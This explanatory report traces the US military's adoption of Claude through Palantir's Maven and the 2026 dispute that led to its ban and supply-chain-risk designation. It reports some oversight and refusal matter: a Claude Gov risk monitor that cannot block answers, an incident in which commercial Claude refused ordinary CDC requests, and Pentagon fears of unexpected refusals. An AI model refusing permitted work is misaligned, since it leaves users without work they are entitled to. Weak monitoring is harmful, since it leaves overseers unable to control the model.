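# How the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's Claude in 2026

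## How Claude came to be used by the US military, 2024 to 2025

On 5 October 2026 the Pentagon said it had stopped using the products of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. This was more than a month after the deadline Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set for removing them, the Spanish news site Qué! reported in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). Accounts conflict over Claude's use in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software for intelligence and targeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's work had moved off Claude months before, but reports citing BBC sources said Claude was still running there late that month.

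Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize documents and write code. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company launched Claude in March 2023 as a general commercial product. By 2026, Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model (the industry's term for the most capable models of the day) and the only one on its classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time and relied on a newspaper report for this claim, but Pentagon officials, who had no reason to flatter the company, have described the same dependence.

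### Routes and networks

A commercial model can reach military users in three ways. The Pentagon can sign a contract with the developer. A defense contractor can build the model into software the military already uses, with the developer as its supplier. Or the Pentagon can offer commercial models on its own platform. These routes coexist. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed an Army workspace for language models alongside models embedded in larger data platforms, including Maven.

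The US military first used Claude through a contractor, which is also how Claude entered classified work. Anthropic later had a direct contract and negotiated for a place on the government platform.

The network the model runs on also matters. The Pentagon does its everyday business on unclassified networks and keeps classified material on separate ones. It grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not classified. Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret, and Top Secret material is above Level 6. Approval at one level does not carry over to the next, so an officer may have a chatbot on an unclassified office computer but nothing comparable on the Secret network.

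Getting software onto a classified network is slow. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that software changes there can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. A frontier model has to pass security reviews, run inside an accredited environment and work with the systems already there. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Anthropic's suit, treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is running in a national security system.

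### Maven, and where a language model sits in it

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces. It focused first on drone video, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project early but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner. The project led to a software platform called the Maven Smart System, which reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates roughly 80,000 users in 2026 by extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months.

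The platform puts intelligence from many sources on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan satellite and drone imagery and draw yellow boxes around potential targets. Analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, compare them by flight time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this sequence used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving data between them by hand.

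Most of this does not need a language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. The Corps achieved this before Claude arrived on Palantir's classified platform.

Palantir connects the language model through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, which it also sells to businesses. AIP supplies the tools and connections, and another company's model does the reading and writing. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes a tool for analysing documents that users upload, another for setting up assistants with access to particular data, and a third for building small functions without writing code. There is also a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is a notoriously slow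 process. An analyst types a question in ordinary English, and the model reads through reports or thousands of computer-vision detections and returns a summary or a pattern. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that credits the BBC, describes Claude's job in Maven as sorting and analysing information.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not matter very much to the Maven system as a whole. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing bomb damage are older than any large language model, and Claude appears to be an add-on, a sophisticated interface that makes the operator's work simpler. Kahn similarly describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, behaving more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and having no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

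An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplied Maven's computer-vision models, however, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test backs this estimate. It is still compatible with the add-on view, because people can depend on a component in their daily work even if engineers can remove it.

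The harder disagreement is over what Claude contributes to a decision. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps coordinate Maven's other modules. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts read an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, which is much more than summarizing. Both statements could be true, since proposing a course of action is slightly different from naming a target. The public evidence cannot resolve the disagreement because much of it consists of Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, one of which, from 2023, showed features that the company was still planning.

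### From the Palantir partnership to GenAI.mil

Anthropic says it began preparing for government work in 2023, by seeking security approvals and forming partnerships with cloud providers. The decisive step came on 7 November 2024, when Palantir and Anthropic announced that, together with Amazon Web Services, they would offer the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defense agencies inside AIP, Palantir's AI platform. Palantir hosted the models in an environment that already had Level 6 accreditation, which few companies held, and called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified settings. The advertised uses were clerical and analytic: processing large volumes of data, spotting trends, and reviewing documents. As evidence that it worked, Palantir cited a customer outside the military, an American insurer that had cut an underwriting task from two weeks to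 three hours.

Anthropic then built versions of Claude for these customers, called Claude Gov. The company announced them in early June 2025, but Pentagon users had been able to use them through partner platforms since March, according to Judge Lin's summary of the facts. The main change was in how often the model refuses requests. A commercial Claude model may refuse to work with a document that has classified markings or to provide threat analysis. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material and is better at the languages, intelligence documents and cybersecurity data that these agencies work with.

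The terms of use were also looser, and by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce these limits technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block or alter an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon raised no security objection to the restrictions in this period. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

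In June 2025 Claude also received approval for unclassified cloud systems at Levels 4 and 5. It had already been available at Level 6, the secret level, for seven months through Palantir's accreditation.

Anthropic's direct contract with the Pentagon came last. On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". The Pentagon could spend up to that amount but had not promised to, so the usual shorthand, "a $200 million contract", overstates what Anthropic had secured. The Pentagon had earlier studied generative AI for almost 18 months through Task Force Lima (Breaking Defense, 2025), and it now wanted "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, and noted in the same announcement that Claude was already part of Palantir's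 workflows on classified networks. Claude had therefore not entered Maven through the July contract, so cancelling that contract would not by itself remove it.

A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

The Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with a Google model, Gemini for Government. Michael promised that "3 million employees, warfighters, and contractors" would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. This scale was new, but the platform was for unclassified work. Its tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at Level 5, according to the launch announcement from the War Department (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, Hegseth suggested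 using the platform to write documents and do research, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The Pentagon later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Anthropic had been negotiating since the fall to add Claude, and in those talks the Pentagon asked it to give up its usage restrictions.

So at the end of 2025 Google had the unclassified desktop and Anthropic had the classified networks.

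### Why Claude was there before its rivals

The four companies received awards with the same ceiling on the same day, so money does not explain why Claude was still the only frontier model known to be working on classified systems seven months later. The Pentagon said that OpenAI's and xAI's models had clearance for those systems only after its quarrel with Anthropic had begun, as OPB reported in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

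Claude's quality is a weaker explanation for its military use than it seems. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. Anthropic also said in its complaint that the Pentagon had judged Claude the best solution for some projects under the July agreement. Some defense staff reportedly preferred it. But none of this evidence compares Claude with a rival on classified networks, where no rival was available.

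Anthropic had an early start and a partner, Palantir, that already served the military. When the partnership began, Axios observed in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that companies that had mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage in selling it AI. Palantir had mastered them, and it also had an accredited environment and military users. Anthropic had to supply a model that worked in that environment. A competitor arriving in 2025 faced the same security reviews and then had to fit into systems where Claude was already running.

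Claude was the first model from a frontier AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, but not the first AI model there. Palantir's AIP was offering some models before Claude arrived, as Defense One points out. Nothing in AIP's design tied it to one supplier. Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, and commercial customers choose models from a catalog.

The Pentagon attributed its reliance on Claude mainly to the difficulty of integration. Michael said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that he could not easily switch on a few other models, because working inside classified systems takes far more than putting software on a public cloud. In September he called the arrangement a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave the military with a second-rate model,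 as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By his account, the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and in the fall of 2025 it opened negotiations with Anthropic over what the military could do with it.

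## The dispute over contract terms, January and February 2026

The talks in fall 2025 started with a single product, a version of Claude for GenAI.mil. Anthropic said in its complaint that by the end of the year the Pentagon had widened them to cover every present and future use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its usage policy and let the military use the model for "all lawful purposes". The phrase appears in some documents as "all lawful uses" or "any lawful use", with the same meaning.

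Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both had been in its terms for Pentagon work from the beginning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company accepted 98 to 99 percent of military uses, according to PPC Land.

### From a hypothetical question to an ultimatum

In early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse Claude's help in stopping a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told Michael to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said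 that every draft the company had proposed allowed missile defense.

Michael later repeated the charge in a court declaration, writing that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Both sides may be describing the same remark. A company that offers to grant exceptions on request probably thinks it is being flexible, while an official responsible for missile defense hears that he will have to call the company during a war. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

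On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that made the Pentagon's negotiating position a rule for all suppliers. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). Defense One (2026) reported that he also barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful.

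Hegseth followed the strategy with a speech on 12 January (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). He attacked "woke AI" and promised that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The speech combined two largely unrelated complaints. A model can be free of political slant and still come with a contract that forbids autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's exceptions were contract terms.

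The Trump administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had called Donald Trump a "feudal warlord". Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials and lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. By September 2025 its limits on surveillance had also caused friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration authorities. A month later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. Amodei met Trump officials and senators in December to repair relations. It is unclear how much this history affected the contract talks, though Anthropic later argued in court that the government had retaliated against it for its views.

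Emails made public on 30 June show the talks getting worse. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei that he hoped to hear a "revised POV". On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic proposed. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. Michael found the limits "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also told Amodei that the Pentagon drew no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. If so, an exemption for missile defense could not settle much, because it depended on that distinction.

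The dispute then extended to a specific military operation. US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and in mid-February Axios reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval, because "people were shot". Anthropic flatly denied this, saying it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. According to Albergotti, the question alarmed a Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon.

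The court record describes what appears to be the same episode, but its account is more limited than the official's. Michael described a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Judge Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job, and that Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. So the operation did not test either of the two exceptions, but it did affect trust. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) identifies Michael as the official who remembers defense leaders realizing how much they depended on Anthropic and that they could lose access.

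Pentagon officials now made their threats through the press. One told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". The threatened penalty was a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Every company that did business with the Pentagon would then have to certify that it did not use Claude in its own workflows, even for work unrelated to the military. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, against annual revenue of $14 billion. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but it could lose far more money if customers who also sold to the military stopped using Claude.

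Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the court, and nobody disputes her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

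Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The contradiction makes it harder to believe that Hegseth thought the software was dangerous. It does not show that he was bluffing, because a government can make two contradictory threats to get something else it wants.

The Pentagon sent new contract language on the night of 25 February and called it a final offer. Anthropic said the next day that the text made "virtually no progress" and included legal wording that would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside whenever it liked, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). Amodei published his refusal the same day. Michael responded by calling him a "liar" with a "God complex".

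### Anthropic's reasons for the two exceptions

Most of the refusal reads as support for working with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that he wanted this to continue. He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused to remove the two exceptions, and he gave a different kind of reason for each.

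Amodei's main reason for objecting to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was that the technology does not work well enough. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those both armies use in Ukraine. A language model produces its answers by sampling from probabilities, so it can respond differently to the same prompt, and it sometimes states falsehoods with confidence. A person reading the answer may catch a mistake, but a fully autonomous weapon would act without that check. Anthropic told the court that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for use in such weapons. In an interview excerpt that WBUR (2026) broadcast, Amodei said "there's a basic unpredictability" to these models that nobody has solved. He also doubted that fully autonomous weapons could exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, at least without safeguards that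 do not yet exist.

Amodei objected to using present technology in fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. The Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

Missile defense complicates the argument, because a model that is too unpredictable to fire on people is presumably just as unpredictable when it fires on missiles. The difference is in the consequences of a mistake and of waiting for a human to approve each shot. Anthropic was therefore already judging missions case by case, which seems sensible, but the Pentagon did not want a supplier to make that kind of judgment.

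Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance even if Claude could do it perfectly. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but thought that using AI to watch Americans in bulk was "incompatible with democratic values". In a January essay quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had described an AI that reads billions of conversations and could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming". Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. But the main argument was legal. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could analyse data on this scale, so in Amodei's view some uses might be lawful only because the law was out of date.

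Even if the law is out of date, one can ask why a company should fill the gap when Congress can change the law. Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti quotes, objected that rules for military AI were coming out of "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" when Congress should set them. The objection applies to the Pentagon too, because Hegseth was using contract terms to settle a question that Congress had not considered. Anthropic's defense is that it was refusing to sell something, which a company may ordinarily do, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

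### The Pentagon's case against written limits

Michael defended the Pentagon's position in an interview for CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* on the day of Amodei's refusal. He said the contract did not need to bar the uses Anthropic feared because federal law and Pentagon policy already did. The Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own long-standing policies on autonomous weapons, and had invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. Beyond that, he said, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

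These assurances differ in strength because the Pentagon cannot repeal a federal law but can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. In his January strategy, Hegseth had told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach. An acknowledgment of current policy would therefore have bound the Pentagon only while it kept that policy. Anthropic wanted a promise that the Pentagon could not withdraw on its own.

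Michael's better argument was that no private company should control the rules of the US military. He said the military wanted to treat AI "like any other technology", and if it used the technology unlawfully, "that's on us". Voters can remove the government that commands the armed forces, but they have no such power over Anthropic. And if each AI company wrote its own exceptions, officers would have to know which model a piece of software used before they knew what they could do with it. Judge Lin summarized the dispute similarly in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, writing that the Pentagon says that it, and no private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

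Officials also said that the two exceptions were vague. Nobody had settled exactly what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon did not want to negotiate each doubtful case with a supplier. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one official told Albergotti, adding that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A related fear was that Claude would unexpectedly refuse a task. The government's lawyers later pointed repeatedly to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The military had Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests. Anthropic also could not see what the military did with Claude or block it, so the exceptions amounted to a promise by the Pentagon.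 They were therefore a weak safeguard and gave Anthropic little power to veto military uses of Claude.

The Pentagon's two main arguments are in tension. If the law and existing policy already rule out these uses permanently, the Pentagon would have given up very little by repeating the prohibitions in a contract. Michael refused, saying that the United States had to be prepared for what China might do and that he would never promise a company in writing that the military could not defend itself. The sensible reading is that current rules bar the uses, but the government may one day change those rules and does not want to need a supplier's permission when it does. That is a coherent position for a military, but it also means that current rules did not give Anthropic the lasting guarantee it had asked for.

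### What OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors raised no such concerns, but the reporting from that month was mixed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users for military work on unclassified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use their models for "all lawful purposes" on classified systems too. In mid-February an official claimed to Axios that one of the three had accepted this and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. A person familiar with those talks told Axios that much remained undecided.

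xAI was evidently the company that had accepted. By 26 February it had signed a contract for classified work on the Pentagon's terms, while talks with OpenAI and Google were speeding up. Sources doubted that xAI's Grok could simply replace Claude. Michael held stock in xAI, according to financial disclosures noted by The Next Web, but the disclosures do not show that this affected how he negotiated.

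OpenAI's case complicates Hegseth's claim most. On 27 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company shared Anthropic's red lines, according to a headline collected by Frontier Voices. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a petition that week asking their employers to take Anthropic's position. The Pentagon still soon reached an agreement with OpenAI. However, a company can oppose mass surveillance and still sign a contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance, and Anthropic's talks broke down over that difference.

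### The last offer and data bought from brokers

The clearest example is data that Americans generate without much thought. Phones, apps and websites record where people go and what they read. Brokers gather these records from advertising marketplaces and other tracking systems, then repackage and sell them. Bang and Gallagher reported for Bloomberg that US agencies, including the Pentagon, have bought browsing and location data from brokers.

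The government often needs a warrant to search people or to force a company to hand over records about them. But Amodei pointed out that it needs no warrant to buy detailed records of where Americans go, what they look at online and whom they associate with. He added that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged the privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

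An agency that buys a year of location records for one city may get no names, but it can easily connect a phone to a person if the phone spends every night at one address and every working day at another. Adding browsing history and card payments might reveal an illness, a debt or attendance at a political meeting. An analyst with enough time could always have done this for one resident, but a model like Claude could help do it for everyone in the file. Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that analysing bought data in bulk "actually isn't illegal" and "was just never useful before the era of AI."

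The "all lawful purposes" term would let the Pentagon give Claude that file, but Anthropic's exception would not, because it depended on how many Americans the government was watching, regardless of whether it had obtained the data legally. Citing the surveillance laws in the contract, as Michael offered, would not have helped, since the Pentagon could obey those laws and still give Claude the file. On this example, his claim that the law already barred what Anthropic feared is wrong, unless "mass surveillance" means only unlawful surveillance. Amodei told Michael by email that US law does allow some domestic surveillance and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

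The example also partly supports the Pentagon's complaint about vagueness. Agencies buy these datasets to find foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, but the files can include Americans nobody was looking for. It is not obvious at what point a search for a foreign agent in such a file becomes mass surveillance of everyone else in it. A contract could have tried to define that point, but the two sides were arguing over whether a limit should exist.

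The two sides were apparently discussing purchased data about Americans when the talks ended. Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* cites a source who said that Michael was on the phone on 27 February offering a deal that would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location data, web browsing data and personal financial information bought from brokers. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that Michael pushed for commercial data including locations and browsing histories, and The Atlantic gave a longer list that included search histories, questions put to chatbots and credit card transactions. All three accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people, but they agree that the talks concerned purchased data.

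Anthropic countered by offering to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, which agencies could buy. The Pentagon rejected the offer.

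In June 2026, the government issued a memorandum banning the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban would not have settled this argument, because it would seem not to cover an agency that buys data lawfully and has authority to analyse it.

During the call on 27 February Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the line, and Anthropic's executives turned him down. Shortly afterwards Hegseth announced that the talks were over and that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

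## The ban of 27 February and the designation of March 2026

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced a second measure on X a little over an hour later, and the Pentagon made its formal designation the following week. The three measures applied to different people and rested on different authority.

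Published accounts soon confused these measures. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported on 27 February that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, when Hegseth had only ordered it to do so. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) attributed to Trump a ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic that appeared only in Hegseth's post. These errors mattered to contractors, who needed to know which measure applied to them to decide whether they could keep Claude.

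### Trump's order to federal agencies

Trump's order applied only to federal agencies. He told them to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use" of Anthropic's technology, but allowed a six-month phaseout for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were already using it. It is unclear which other agencies he meant. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phaseout. He named no statute, so the order seems to have rested on his general control of the executive branch. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later ruled that Anthropic had not shown he lacked that power, though she found the order unlawful for other reasons.

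Civilian agencies mostly moved to stop using Claude without waiting for the six months to end. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday, 2 March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

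They did all this based on a social media post. The law firm Wiley pointed out that spring, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, that the administration had issued neither government-wide instructions for carrying out Trump's order nor an exclusion order, the formal instrument for barring a supplier across agencies.

### Hegseth's order to contractors

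Hegseth's post went much further and restricted private business. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that, "effective immediately", no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made no exception for work unrelated to defense. Judge Lin called this a secondary boycott, because it hurt Anthropic by threatening the companies that trade with it.

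Taken literally, the ban was nearly unworkable. Google and Amazon both supply the Pentagon, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, lists each as an owner of at least 10 percent of Anthropic's stock. Palantir, which had brought Claude into Maven, would have had to stop dealing with Anthropic that evening. But in his next sentence Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which it could hardly do on classified networks without Palantir.

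Anthropic said the same evening that Hegseth could not bar contractors from working with the company, Axios reported. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew the post, and the lawyers would not agree to a court order against it. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no more work to companies that kept using Claude.

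In response to the threat, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, according to evidence that Judge Lin summarized. Several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their relationship with the company.

### The formal designation

Press accounts give different dates for the designation because the Pentagon did not announce it until Thursday, 5 March. Hegseth sent Anthropic two letters, each under a different statute, and both took effect immediately. The letters are dated 3 March, and the company received them on 4 March. The next day the Pentagon said it had "officially informed Anthropic leadership" that the company and its products were a supply-chain risk, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*.

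On 2 March Michael wrote the memorandum on which the designation rested, calling Anthropic a "hostile party". But he was still trying to reach a deal, and on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By late on 5 March he was posting that the Pentagon had no active negotiation with the company (Fatimah, 2026, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

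The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without a designation. It can end a contract whenever that is in the government's interest, and it can negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. In extreme cases it can debar a company from government contracts, but the company gets notice and a formal chance to object. A designation is quicker, but Congress wrote both statutes Hegseth used for a narrower danger than a disagreement over terms.

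### The defense procurement law of 2010

One letter cited section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the armed forces. Congress passed the provision in 2010 because it feared that a globalized computer industry had left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. Only the Pentagon can use it in this way, and only for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon.

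The law defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. A router with hidden code that copies messages to a foreign intelligence service would be a clear case.

The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* requires the defense secretary to take several steps before an exclusion. He must first consult procurement officials or others with relevant knowledge. He must then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce supply-chain risk, and that no milder measure would reasonably suffice. He must also notify committees of Congress, explaining the risk and the milder measures he considered.

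The Pentagon's own regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case, Michael wrote the assessment himself, though he was the official negotiating with the company. He told the court that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after the Pentagon reorganized in 2025. The four-page assessment is dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, so it came after the decision it was supposed to inform.

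Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier. Judge Lin presumed this was because Congress expected most targets to be foreign companies with no constitutional right to a hearing. The letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the exclusion applied in the meantime.

An exclusion under section 3252 bars a supplier from Pentagon purchases for national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. The secretary cannot use the section to bar the supplier from selling to other agencies or to make every defense contractor stop dealing with it.

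### FASCSA and its urgent exception

The other letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), specifically section 4713 of Title 41, the US Code's title on public contracts. The head of any executive agency can use section 4713, which covers software and information technology services more broadly than the 2010 law does. Congress passed the act after recent cases involving Kaspersky, a Russian security software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

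Its definition similarly describes the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. In its brief, Anthropic attributed these acts to "hostile actors", but that phrase is the company's own summary of the definition.

The main difference is that FASCSA normally lets the company respond in writing before the agency decides. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer first make a joint recommendation that reviews the risk assessment. The agency must then notify the company of the recommendation and share the information behind it, unless there is a special reason to withhold that information. The company has 30 days to reply with evidence and argument. The agency head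 can decide only after that, and must make the same two findings as under the 2010 law.

If Hegseth had followed this sequence from 3 March, Anthropic would have had until early April to reply. He instead used an exception that lets an agency head act at once when an "urgent national security interest" requires it, but only as far as the urgency makes necessary. According to Anthropic, the exception lets the agency change the order of the steps but not skip them.

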